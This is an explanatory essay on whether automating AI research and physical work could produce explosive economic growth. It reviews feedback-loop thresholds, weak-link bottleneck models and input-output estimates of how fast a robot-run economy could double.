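In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements faster. Suppose that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 2%, and a 1% increase in capability speeds up further improvements by 0.3%. The strength of the loop is the product of these two elasticities, $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, so it would be zero if either elasticity were zero.

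Past progress also affects new progress directly, by making ideas easier or harder to find, and the effects of separate loops add up. If 1% better algorithms directly speed up further improvements by 0.5%, and the other loop adds 0.6%, the total is $0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1$. Growth fades if the total is below 1, stays exponential at exactly 1 and accelerates above it. In this example, the growth rate of algorithms therefore rises, although neither loop could raise it alone.

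Jones's equation is a special case of this rule. The direct effect of past progress has a strength of $1-\beta$, and AI researchers add $\lambda$, for a total of $1+\lambda-\beta$. This is above 1 whenever $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$.

The same method can include the investment loop, even if revenue only buys more chips for training and the algorithms stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if this loop were strong enough, spending on chips or data could make AI progress accelerate by itself. Revenue can also feed the loop through research, by paying for experiments or more AI researchers. But each added loop introduces elasticities that nobody has measured well. The September 2026 calibration that put AI below the threshold left out the investment loop.

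### Innovation networks

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. In its model, research in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

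The condition is easiest to follow with three areas of research: AI software, computer hardware, and technology for the rest of the economy. The total amount of AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how much computing power each dollar of hardware provides, and how much capital the economy has. If returns to effort are constant, growth is explosive when

$$\frac{f_S}{\beta_S} + \frac{f_H}{\beta_H} + \frac{f_A}{\beta_A\,\omega} + f_Y > 1.$$

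Each $f$ is the share of work that AI does in one area, each $\beta$ is that area's difficulty parameter, and $\omega$ is labour's share of income. The terms show what happens if the amount of AI labour rises by 1%:

- **Software, $f_S/\beta_S$.** Research effort on software rises by $f_S$%. Dividing by the difficulty parameter gives the eventual improvement in software, and AI labour rises by the same percentage.
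- **Hardware, $f_H/\beta_H$.** Research effort on hardware rises by $f_H$%, and better chips add to AI labour in the same way.
- **Other technology, $f_A/(\beta_A\omega)$.** Technology in the rest of the economy improves by $f_A/\beta_A$%, which raises output. Part of the extra output becomes machines and buildings, which raise output again. With a labour share of 0.6, this makes the original gain about 1.7 times as large ($1/0.6$). The larger economy can then buy more chips.
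- **Production, $f_Y$.** AI also does a share of the economy's ordinary work. Output and capital eventually rise by $f_Y$%, which again pays for more chips.

If these effects add up to more than 1%, the next increase in AI labour is larger than the original one. The effects can be added because every loop passes through AI labour.

Davidson and colleagues use difficulty parameters of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the whole economy, with a labour share of about 0.6. The table gives the strength of each loop under different amounts of automation:

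| Loop | Everything automated | 13.3% automated everywhere | Only 20% of hardware research automated | All software research and 5% of everything else automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Hardware | 5.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Other technology | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Production | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | **7.54** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.33** |

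Growth therefore reaches the threshold when AI does about 13% of the work everywhere, or 20% of hardware research alone. Automating all software research alone is borderline, because the total is exactly 1.

The formula is also consistent with the simpler models in the previous section. If machines do all the production but no research, the total is 1, which gives the steady growth of machines that only copy themselves. If AI does all the research outside software and hardware but no production, the total is only 0.54. This matches Trammell and Korinek's conclusion that automating research alone might not raise growth much. That conclusion applies less to chip research, where the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly.

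### How far to trust the thresholds

The low thresholds depend mainly on hardware, which supplies two thirds of the total in the 13% case. The difficulty parameter for hardware comes from decades in which chipmakers kept making transistors smaller. If improving hardware became as hard as improving software, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 28%, and automating hardware research alone would be enough only if AI did all of it. This is quite possible, since Forethought estimates that chips can improve only about a hundredfold within the current approach, or fewer than seven doublings, though new approaches could allow more.

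The thresholds also look too low given the history of chip design. Chip designers have used software to lay out and check their circuits for decades. If that counted as automating a fifth of hardware research, the formula would have predicted explosive growth long ago. Design software may do much less than a fifth of the work when tasks are weighted by importance, but then the thresholds are hard to compare with any share of tasks that a survey might measure. Or the tasks left to people may hold the rest back more than the formula implies. Davidson and colleagues extend their model to include such bottlenecks and find that growth can still be explosive if automation advances fast enough.

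Their most striking result comes from a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, as in the last column of the table, the model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output, within six years. This small amount of automation elsewhere matters so much because, in the formula, software alone is already at the threshold, so a small contribution from hardware is enough to push the total above it.

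But a total this close to the threshold is sensitive to error. If the difficulty parameter for software were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would fall from 1.33 to just under 1, and growth would eventually fade. The result also assumes that AI can do all of software research, much more than the 5% assumed elsewhere.

The six-year date is less reliable than the conclusion that growth would accelerate, because equations of this kind let each improvement feed into the next immediately. In practice, most of the help from outside software would come through hardware, where it takes many months to put a new chip design into production and years to build a factory. Ord's objection that growth cannot become infinite unless such delays shrink towards zero is therefore especially strong here. Delays would not necessarily stop growth from accelerating, but they could spread six years of simulated progress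 over a much longer period.

### Loops that weaken as they run

A loop that is strong enough today may not stay that way, because elasticities can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI development more than others, which could cause growth spurts that soon end. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45%. Making it a million times as efficient cuts the total by only 50%, because the other process has not changed.

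Some improvements also have a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, research can at most double that use. Other algorithms have improved by many powers of ten and may have much further to go. A measured acceleration would therefore be more significant if it came from several kinds of improvement rather than one.

The research loop could also accelerate without adding much to economic output. It needs only the abilities that help AI improve AI, such as writing fast code and running experiments whose results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad capabilities that raise output in other work. The two might improve together, but broad capabilities could depend on data that better algorithms do not provide, such as records of how people do jobs with no clear measure of success.

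In that case, AI might solve old problems in mathematics and make its own training far cheaper, while progress in less orderly work remained slow. The investment loop would get less revenue from the rest of the economy. A narrow system might still discover a way for AI to learn new jobs from very few examples, and the acceleration would then spread to other work. The growth equations can't be used to determine how likely this is, because the link between research ability and economic output is one of their assumptions.

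## Growth theory: tasks that hold the rest back

Models in which automating 13% or 20% of the work sets off explosive growth assume that plenty of one kind of work can largely make up for a shortage of another. Many economists doubt this. They think tasks are often complements, each useful only together with the others, so the slowest tasks, which they call weak links, limit the total. The usual illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber O-rings brittle and they leaked. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts how the disaster partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model of economic development. Better engines would not have saved the shuttle, and by the same reasoning, cheap software might do little for an economy that is short of nurses and electricians.

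### How much free work adds

Economists usually write the argument with a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i a_i X_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$Y$ is output, $X_i$ is how much of task $i$ gets done, and $a_i$ is that task's weight. The weights add up to 1, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With an elasticity of one half, both exponents are −1. For two equally important groups of tasks, the formula becomes

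$$Y = \frac{1}{\frac{0.5}{X_1} + \frac{0.5}{X_2}}.$$

If both groups, each half of all tasks, start at 1, output is 1. A tenfold increase in the first group raises output to 1.82, and even an unlimited amount of it would only double output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a general rule. If tasks that account for a share $s$ of output become free, and the amount of all other work stays the same, output is multiplied by

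$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

The table applies this rule to several shares and elasticities:

| Tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of output | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive labour, a third of output | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of output | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
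| 95% of output | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

With an elasticity of one, making even a single task free would give infinite output.

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They cite a review that puts the average elasticity between capital and labour at that level, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits because firms can also move whole tasks from workers to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves. They also note that computers' share of business income in the United States has fallen from 4.3% to 3.0% since about 2000, although computing power has grown enormously. The formula predicts such a fall when the elasticity is below one, but the fall doesn't narrow the value much further. Free cognitive labour would multiply output by 2.6 at an elasticity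 of 0.7, compared with 1.19 at 0.3.

The rule also leaves out what displaced workers do next. In the two-group example, if people did all the work at first and moved to the second group once the first became free, $X_2$ would double and output would quadruple. For cognitive labour at an elasticity of 0.3, if the displaced half of the workforce could do physical jobs as well as the people already in them, the gain would rise from 19% to almost 50%. Many could not, at least at first, but the small numbers in the table are still closer to the immediate effect than to the eventual one.

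### Why slow sectors take over spending

As a task gets cheaper, people may spend less on it even though they use far more of it. In the two-group example, a tenfold expansion of the first group cuts its share of spending from 50% to 9%. A second cuts it to 1%, and by then further improvements hardly affect total output. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Agriculture is the classic case, since its productivity has grown rapidly while its share of the economy has fallen towards zero.

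In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this to AI and argued that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy approaches full automation, yet it grows at a steady rate. Workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks they still do are essential and expensive.

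Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, adds that many of the sectors that are already large are government-run or subsidised, and will be slow to use AI well. Private companies may depend on these sectors too. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the pace of new medicines would depend on how quickly the US Food and Drug Administration could approve them. Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, which would make the economy about 18% larger by 2060 than it would otherwise be.

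The drug example involves a rule, which governments can change, though often slowly. But it shows that a task can remain a bottleneck even after machines can do it. Cowen's broader argument about slow sectors better explains why total output might grow slowly than why the feedback loops would stop. For example, a university that refuses to use AI may take up a growing share of national spending without delaying the construction of robot factories.

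### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti also use the formula to estimate how much automation has contributed to US growth. To find the share of tasks that machines were doing in each period, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this a "heroic measurement". The tool estimated the share at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

On these figures, machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950 but existing machines had kept improving, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks, because the gains from better machines on a fixed set of tasks are soon limited by weak links, the tasks that hold the rest back.

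In these simulations, automation produces ideas and the ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

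Charles Jones, who also devised the research equation, draws on these results in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an essay for a general audience. He writes that faster growth is distinctly possible, but that the large gains are delayed because machines must first take over the vast majority of the weak links. When he presented updated simulations in May 2026, he concluded that growth could explode, "but slowly". In the fast case, growth reaches 13% by 2040.

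The dates in the fast case are too early to serve as a forecast, even if the mechanism is right, because its growth rate starts above 4%, compared with a long-run US average of 2%. The slow case is closer to explosive growth than its first decades suggest. Jones and Tonetti's measure of the overall feedback is 0.95 in that case, just below the threshold of 1, beyond which growth would have no ceiling. According to their formula, if the share of human tasks keeps shrinking towards zero and the population grows by 1% a year, growth would eventually settle at about 19% a year, though too far in the future to matter much for anyone planning the next few decades.

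### When automation moves fast enough

The weak links themselves can shrink, so bottlenecks need not rule out the explosive growth in Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' model. The weak-link formula gives an idea of how fast automation would have to advance. Suppose machines are so plentiful that only human tasks limit output, and people do not get better at those tasks. If machines take over half of them, the same workers can do twice as much of each remaining task, and fewer tasks are left to hold output back. With an elasticity of 0.3, output can rise 2.7-fold. In general, the growth rate is

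$$g = \frac{x}{1-\sigma},$$

where $x$ is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year.

Jones and Tonetti's figures imply that the share of tasks done by humans fell from 67% to 19% in 73 years, or about 1.7% a year. At an elasticity of 0.3, this gives growth of roughly 2.5% a year, close to the historical rate. For growth of 30% a year, machines would have to automate 21% of the remaining tasks each year, halving the human share about every three years instead of every forty. For growth to keep accelerating, each halving would have to come sooner than the last. The number of machines would also have to increase quickly enough to do all the new work.

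Similar reasoning applies to AI research. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but each halving of their share of tasks raises the maximum combined output of researchers and AI about sixfold. This assumes his elasticity of 0.61 and enough AI labour to do all the other tasks.

Tadepalli estimates how quickly the human share is shrinking from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. That length has doubled every four to seven months. He assumes that longer tasks are rarer, in a pattern where each doubling removes the same fraction of the tasks that only people can do.

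This is how he gets the estimated return of 3.45 for capability, well above the required 1. Other things equal, his formula would still give 1.9 at Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3. But the estimate ranges from 0.6 to 8.2, and it depends on the assumption that the tasks AI cannot yet do are mainly longer versions of those it can. Choosing a promising research question, for example, may be hard for reasons other than length. In 80% of the simulations, efficiency is a tighter limit than capability.

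### Loops that stall partway

Fast automation of some tasks need not carry over to others. Cunningham and colleagues work out when an acceleration in narrow capabilities would spread to broad ones. In the earlier example, past progress and AI research gave the loop a combined strength of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, enough for algorithms to accelerate. Broad capabilities accelerate too if each 1% improvement in algorithms continues to help them as much as before. But if each 1% improvement makes that help 0.2% smaller, the total for broad capabilities is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, and their growth slows even as algorithms accelerate.

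Growth spurts within AI research end for a similar reason. In the earlier case of two training processes, only one of which AI can improve, overall efficiency follows the weak-link formula with an elasticity of one half. Suppose the two processes start with equal shares of computing power, past progress again contributes 0.5 to the loop, and a 1% gain in overall efficiency speeds up AI's work on the improvable process by 3%.

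Because that process uses half the computing power, improving it by 1% raises overall efficiency by only 0.5%, so AI's contribution to the loop is 1.5. As the process improves, it also uses a smaller share of the power, which subtracts another 0.5. The total is 1.5, so progress accelerates. But by the time the process is 1.7 times as efficient, it uses only 37.5% of the power and the total has fallen to 1, so the acceleration ends with training only 25% more efficient overall.

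A stronger loop would last longer, but it would still stall in the same way unless AI also learned to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, for example in making a trained model run faster, and less in designing new model architectures, where checking takes many. A burst of progress on easily checked work would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting acceleration. Computing power for experiments could be another bottleneck.

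### Can machines do the last tasks?

Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities for the very long run. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. If the human share shrinks forever without reaching zero, growth may explode or remain finite, depending on how quickly the share shrinks. If some tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year.

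Even the third case could include a period of rapid growth. With the paper's elasticity of 0.3, making everything free except tasks worth 5% of output would raise output 3.6-fold, which over 20 years would be average growth of 6.6% a year. In the simulation that continues past patterns, the three futures look the same for about 75 years, so no one could tell from ordinary growth statistics which one was coming.

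Jones and Tonetti suggest that people might keep some kinds of work for at least several decades, such as helping a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. The feedback loops depend on some of these tasks much more than others, since robot factories need electrical wiring but not professional athletes. In Jones and Tonetti's model, however, the economy produces a single good that people can consume, invest or use for research, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers slows robot production as much as it slows kindergartens. The model therefore leaves out the case in which machines multiply while services such as haircuts and nursing lag behind. Its slow path probably exaggerates how much such services would hold back the loops, even if it is right about total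 output.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written in reply, Bayesian Investor goes further and predicts that by about 2030 AI will do better than people at whichever of the listed tasks growth requires. He or she argues that once human labour is no longer a weak link, Jones and Tonetti's elasticity will stop mattering and the remaining limits will be things like energy. The post forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Its main evidence is the rapid rise in AI's scores on cognitive tests and a few demonstrations of dexterous robots. Extending that trend to physical work is a large step. Jones gives self-driving cars as a reason for patience, since they are still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known desert race in 2005.

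*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to weak links. But someone can accept the weak-link formula and still expect very fast growth if they think automation will soon reach every task the loops depend on. For physical work, the timing depends mainly on when robots can do most jobs as well as a typical person. Bayesian Investor expects this around the end of the decade, calculates that Jones and Tonetti's slow case implies the 2040s or later, and thinks this difference probably explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth.

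## Calculations from industrial statistics: how fast a robot economy could double

How fast an automated economy could grow depends on how much its machines produce for each dollar they cost. Growth theory does not supply that number, but industrial statistics offer a way to estimate it. Every five years, the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the answers into input-output tables. For each of about 400 industries, the tables record how much of every other industry's product goes into a dollar of output, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium, or the aluminium used to make aircraft.

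The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that his 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) An economy without workers would differ from any in the tables much more than the 1950 economy differed from the 1945 one, although the same arithmetic applies.

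### A two-industry example

Companion tables record each industry's buildings and equipment. With both sets of tables, an analyst can calculate the maximum reproduction rate, which is how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output.

Suppose there are only two industries, machines and energy. The machine industry needs 0.5 machines installed for each machine it makes per year, and each new machine takes one unit of energy. The energy industry needs 0.7 machines installed to supply one unit a year. An output of one machine a year therefore requires 1.2 installed machines, and if every new machine goes to work in one of the two industries, the economy grows at

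$$g = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.7} \approx 0.83$$

a year. Output doubles in 0.69/0.83 years, or 10 months. (All the rates in this section are continuous, so a rate of 0.69 means doubling every year.)

This speed requires the right mix of industries. Out of every 12 machines, 5 should make machines and 7 should supply energy, which yields 10 new machines a year. If only 3 of the 12 supplied energy, there would be enough energy for only 4.3 new machines a year, and most of the machine industry would stand idle until the energy industry caught up.

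Delays also slow growth. If a new machine takes half a year to install, the machines that start work today are the ones the economy made six months ago, when its output was smaller. The growth rate then has to satisfy

$$g = 0.83\,e^{-0.5g},$$

which gives about 0.61 a year, or a doubling time of 14 months.

With hundreds of industries, the same balance becomes

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx.$$

Here $x$ lists the output of every industry. For each unit of output, $A$ gives the materials and energy used up, $D$ gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and $B$ gives the equipment that must be in place. A computer finds the growth rate $g$ and the mix of industries at which all output is used.

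### Binder's estimate for the United States

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, applied this method to 398 US industries in the 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The first part assumes that AI and robots can do all the work but production methods stay as they were in 2017, the year of the latest detailed tables. It first calculates maximum reproduction rates for the case where robots and AI cost nothing. The rate is 0.61 a year if factories keep their current hours, 0.85 if they run as they would in a wartime emergency, pausing only for maintenance, and 1.38 if they never stop. Binder expects automated factories to operate between the wartime schedule and nonstop production.

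Binder accounts for the cost of robots and computing by adding an industry for each. A robot body costs $30,000 and, working almost around the clock, replaces about four people. An AI server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 people, assuming a mid-range estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. Including these costs lowers the emergency-hours rate only from 0.85 to 0.79.

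If both costs were ten times higher, the rate would be 0.46 a year. Binder's later essay plays down even a tenfold increase, but it would lengthen the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. A tenfold error is quite possible, since plausible estimates of the brain's computation span a factor of 10,000.

The table adds Binder's adjustments one at a time, with the growth rate in brackets:

| Adjustment | Current hours | Emergency hours | Never stopping |
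|---|---|---|---|
| Free robots and AI | 14 months (0.61) | 10 months (0.85) | 6 months (1.38) |
| Robots and AI at estimated cost | 15 months (0.56) | 11 months (0.79) | 7 months (1.26) |
| Mining and fuel twice as costly | 16 months (0.51) | 12 months (0.70) | 7 months (1.20) |
| Building and delivery delays | 18 months (0.45) | 14 months (0.59) | 9 months (0.95) |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months (0.23) | 26 months (0.32) | 15 months (0.57) |

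Binder's main result is a doubling time of 9 to 14 months if the economy reinvests everything, or 1.2 to 2.2 years if people consume part of the output. For the slower estimate, he uses a standard economic model of saving, in which the economy grows at 50–60% of its maximum rate. Americans currently consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

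These rates are well above the maximum of 28% a year in the earlier example, where capital was worth three years of output. A country's capital includes houses, shops and offices, and a robot economy devoted to its own growth would build few of them. In Binder's fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to about 20%, while robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4%.

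The United States is fairly typical of rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 17 others, using coarser data. He considers the figures for Ireland and the United Kingdom unreliable. Rates for the rest range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, compared with 0.54 for the United States on the same data. He could not find reliable figures for China, which matters more to the future of manufacturing than most of these countries do.

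### Oil, metals and building time

Oil would run short first. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion more are recoverable. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far went into constructing the buildings and machines that now exist. Doubling that stock would take another 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel for other uses in the meantime. Growing the economy to five times today's size would take at least 2,500 billion, more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times today's size and coal much longer, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

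The doubled mining and fuel costs in the table are meant to cover both poorer ores and the switch to other energy sources, but they look too low for that. With these costs, the rate at emergency hours is 0.70. Binder's direct model of a fully electric economy, using projected 2030 costs, gives 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, even without counting building delays. Solar panels without batteries (0.68) and wind (0.65) come closer, but these figures leave out the storage and backup a real grid would need. Binder agrees that four hours of storage would not be enough for a reliable solar grid, and his later essay puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

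Metals are a smaller problem. When ore contains half as much metal, miners have to process twice as much rock, so equipment costs per tonne of metal roughly double. Copper ore has already declined from about 2% metal in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder estimates that mining a tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much equipment in an economy twice today's size and 3.3 times as much in one ten times as large. In the larger economy, the ore would be close to the point at which copper no longer forms separate mineral grains and the energy needed to extract it jumps at least a hundredfold. But mining uses so little of the economy's capital that realistic increases in equipment for all metals together lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

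The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that producing 30 times today's GDP would take more of the resources we currently use than the world has. Binder's figures support this for oil and perhaps for copper, but not for iron. Aluminium is plentiful and could replace copper in most electrical equipment. Thirty times today's output is nearly five doublings away, so these limits would affect how long fast growth could last more than how fast it could begin.

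Construction delays have a larger effect from the start. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Builders add materials gradually, so the average wait between adding materials and using them in production is about half the construction time. Binder's main result assumes waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. With waits of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the rate at emergency hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, even without costlier mining.

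### Starting from today's economy

The maximum rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and too few machine tools, much like the two-industry economy with too little energy. In the second part of the series, Binder models the transition from today's mix to the right one, using 71 broader industries and requiring that people's consumption never fall below its current level.

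Machinery and metals output can double within months, because those industries are so small today that a little diverted investment expands them quickly. Energy is the slowest of the important industries, since it is already large and needs a lot of equipment for each unit of output. Energy output takes 2.4 years to double if factories run emergency hours, all available output goes into growth and new equipment starts work at once. If new equipment takes half a year to start work and at most half of output is invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30% invested, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

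Total output might therefore take several years to double even after AI could do every job. Prices of physical goods would probably rise at first, as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom, until there were enough robots to replace them. In the model, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

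In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of national output into a self-reproducing robot sector, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. The gap is this small because a sector growing at a rate of 0.6 a year expands tenfold in less than four years. However, the model counts time only from when full automation works, and a sector still developing the ability to make its own parts would grow more slowly.

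### Choosing methods that suit robots

The 2017 production methods were a response to expensive human labour, and some of them would make little sense for robots. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates how much faster the economy could grow if companies switched to other existing or past methods:

- **No human facilities.** Companies could do without most offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Binder is most confident about this change, which raises the maximum rate to 0.88 a year even after allowing for shortened building delays.
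- **Better management.** Average factories could move closer to the performance of the best ones.
- **Less durable equipment.** In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a negligible part of the capital stock. Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner would allow faster growth.
- **More labour, less machinery.** Binder estimates that a robot and its computing cost about 8% of a human wage. Companies could therefore use many more workers with simpler machines.

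All four changes together give a growth rate of 1.28 to 1.41 a year. Binder also calculated the rate if robots could use American production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972 or 1987 wherever those needed less capital. Once labor is cheap, a steel mill that needs fifty workers and few machines may be a better investment than a modern one that needs five workers and many machines. Replacing the fourth change with these older methods gives 1.69 to 1.84. Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, or doubling in roughly four to eight months.

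This range is much less certain than the results from the first part. The older tables are comparable with the 2017 ones for only 97 industries, and nobody has run a factory that combines methods from several decades with a workforce of robots. The AI model Claude estimated the limits on how much cheaper each type of equipment could become, and those estimates were not based on measurements.

Delays also matter more as growth speeds up. In the two-industry example, halving the number of machines needed per unit of output would double the growth rate if installation were instant. With the half-year delay, halving it raises the rate only from 0.61 to about 1.0.

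### How quickly energy could pay for itself

The fourth part of the series covers what better technology could add, beginning with energy. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day has an energy payback time of ten days. Even if everything else required no resources, an economy that ran on such panels could grow by at most 10% a day, so doubling would take at least about a week.

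Current solar power is far slower. In Binder's all-electric version of the US economy, the electricity industry needs 1.6 years of its own output to build and maintain its equipment, the longest of any industry he lists. But most of the material in today's panels is there to help them last for decades outdoors. Binder designed a system to last one year, with panels thin enough for robots to unroll across a field and staple down. Including batteries for the night and 1,000-kilometre power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it.

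Building factories also takes energy, which a rapidly growing economy has little time to spread over their output. Including this energy lengthens the minimum doubling time from about 7 days to 13, and construction and processing delays lengthen it to 16. Binder's other designs give 9 to 23 days, not counting the time materials spend in transport.

The design needs perovskite solar cells, which no company yet makes at scale, and a battery catalyst that must work for a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Building it would also exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium after a few doublings of the world's power supply, though seawater contains more iodine and other cell designs might avoid caesium.

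Even if all this works, energy is only one of the limits. If energy were free in today's economy, the maximum reproduction rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, before accounting for delays. Machine tools, steel and other equipment would then limit growth. Binder suspects that robots and computer chips may be harder to speed up than energy, because their supply chains are longer and more complex. The figure of a few weeks is therefore a limit for one industry and is weak evidence of how fast the whole economy could grow.

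### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, starts earlier, when AI can do mental work but robots cannot yet replace manual workers. In the first stage, AI tells people what to do next through phones or other sensors and coordinates whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work could double output, better-run companies could triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double it again. They round the combined increase to about tenfold.

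The tenfold figure looks too high. Twice as many workers would not produce twice as much with the same machines, for the same reasons that human labour is a bottleneck. The gains from better-run companies also depend on how much of the gap between average and top companies AI could close. Davidson and Hadshar think AI could close most of it quickly. Binder attributes only about a third of the gap to things AI could replace, such as management and research, and estimates a gain of roughly 10% instead of 200%.

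In the second stage, robots run the factories. Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how soon they could double in number:

1. **From factory output.** US manufacturing companies produced about half as much value in 2022 as their physical capital was worth, which suggests a doubling time of around two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.
2. **From the price of a robot.** A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. New robots would also need new factories, which raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheap AI labour in robot manufacturing might bring it back to about one.

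The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it seems, because the first method is a simplified version of his, and Davidson and Hadshar credit him with suggesting the approach. They are also less certain than their headline figure implies. After considering how the transition might work in practice, they conclude that the first doublings would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades". In a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one of its authors said that the calculations assume all output goes into making more robots. If people kept consuming 80% of it, each doubling would take five times as long.

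Growth becomes much faster later, as manufacturers learn from making more robots. In many industries, costs halve after production doubles one to five times. Davidson and Hadshar expect something similar for robots, and each time the cost halves, the growth rate doubles. If the cost halves every three doublings of the robot population and the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take 18 months in total and the three after that take nine months. After about 17 doublings, the number of robots would double roughly every week. If there were fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots at the start, there would be about 13 billion by then, far below the 100 trillion that Davidson and Hadshar think sunlight could power.

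This calculation covers only robots, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that slower progress in factories or other equipment could limit their growth. Installation delays are an even bigger obstacle. If machines in the two-industry example became a hundred times as productive, output could double in three days with instant installation. With the half-year delay, it would take more than six weeks, so doubling in days also requires far faster construction.

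In the third stage, very small machines would build things from the scale of atoms upward. Small objects take less time to make. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so it is physically possible for some machines as complex as animals with brains to copy themselves quickly. However, these animals cannot build industrial equipment such as power stations. Davidson and Hadshar originally called the biological speeds an upper bound. After a reader objected that engineers might outdo evolution, one of them withdrew that description and said the true limit could be faster or slower.

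### Computer chips as a hidden bottleneck

Chip factories are hard to fit into estimates that treat machines as interchangeable. An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung factory argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that AI and capable humanoid robots together would raise the growth of advanced chip production from 14% a year to only about 17 or 18% over the next two to three years. At that rate, output would double in a little over four years instead of about five.

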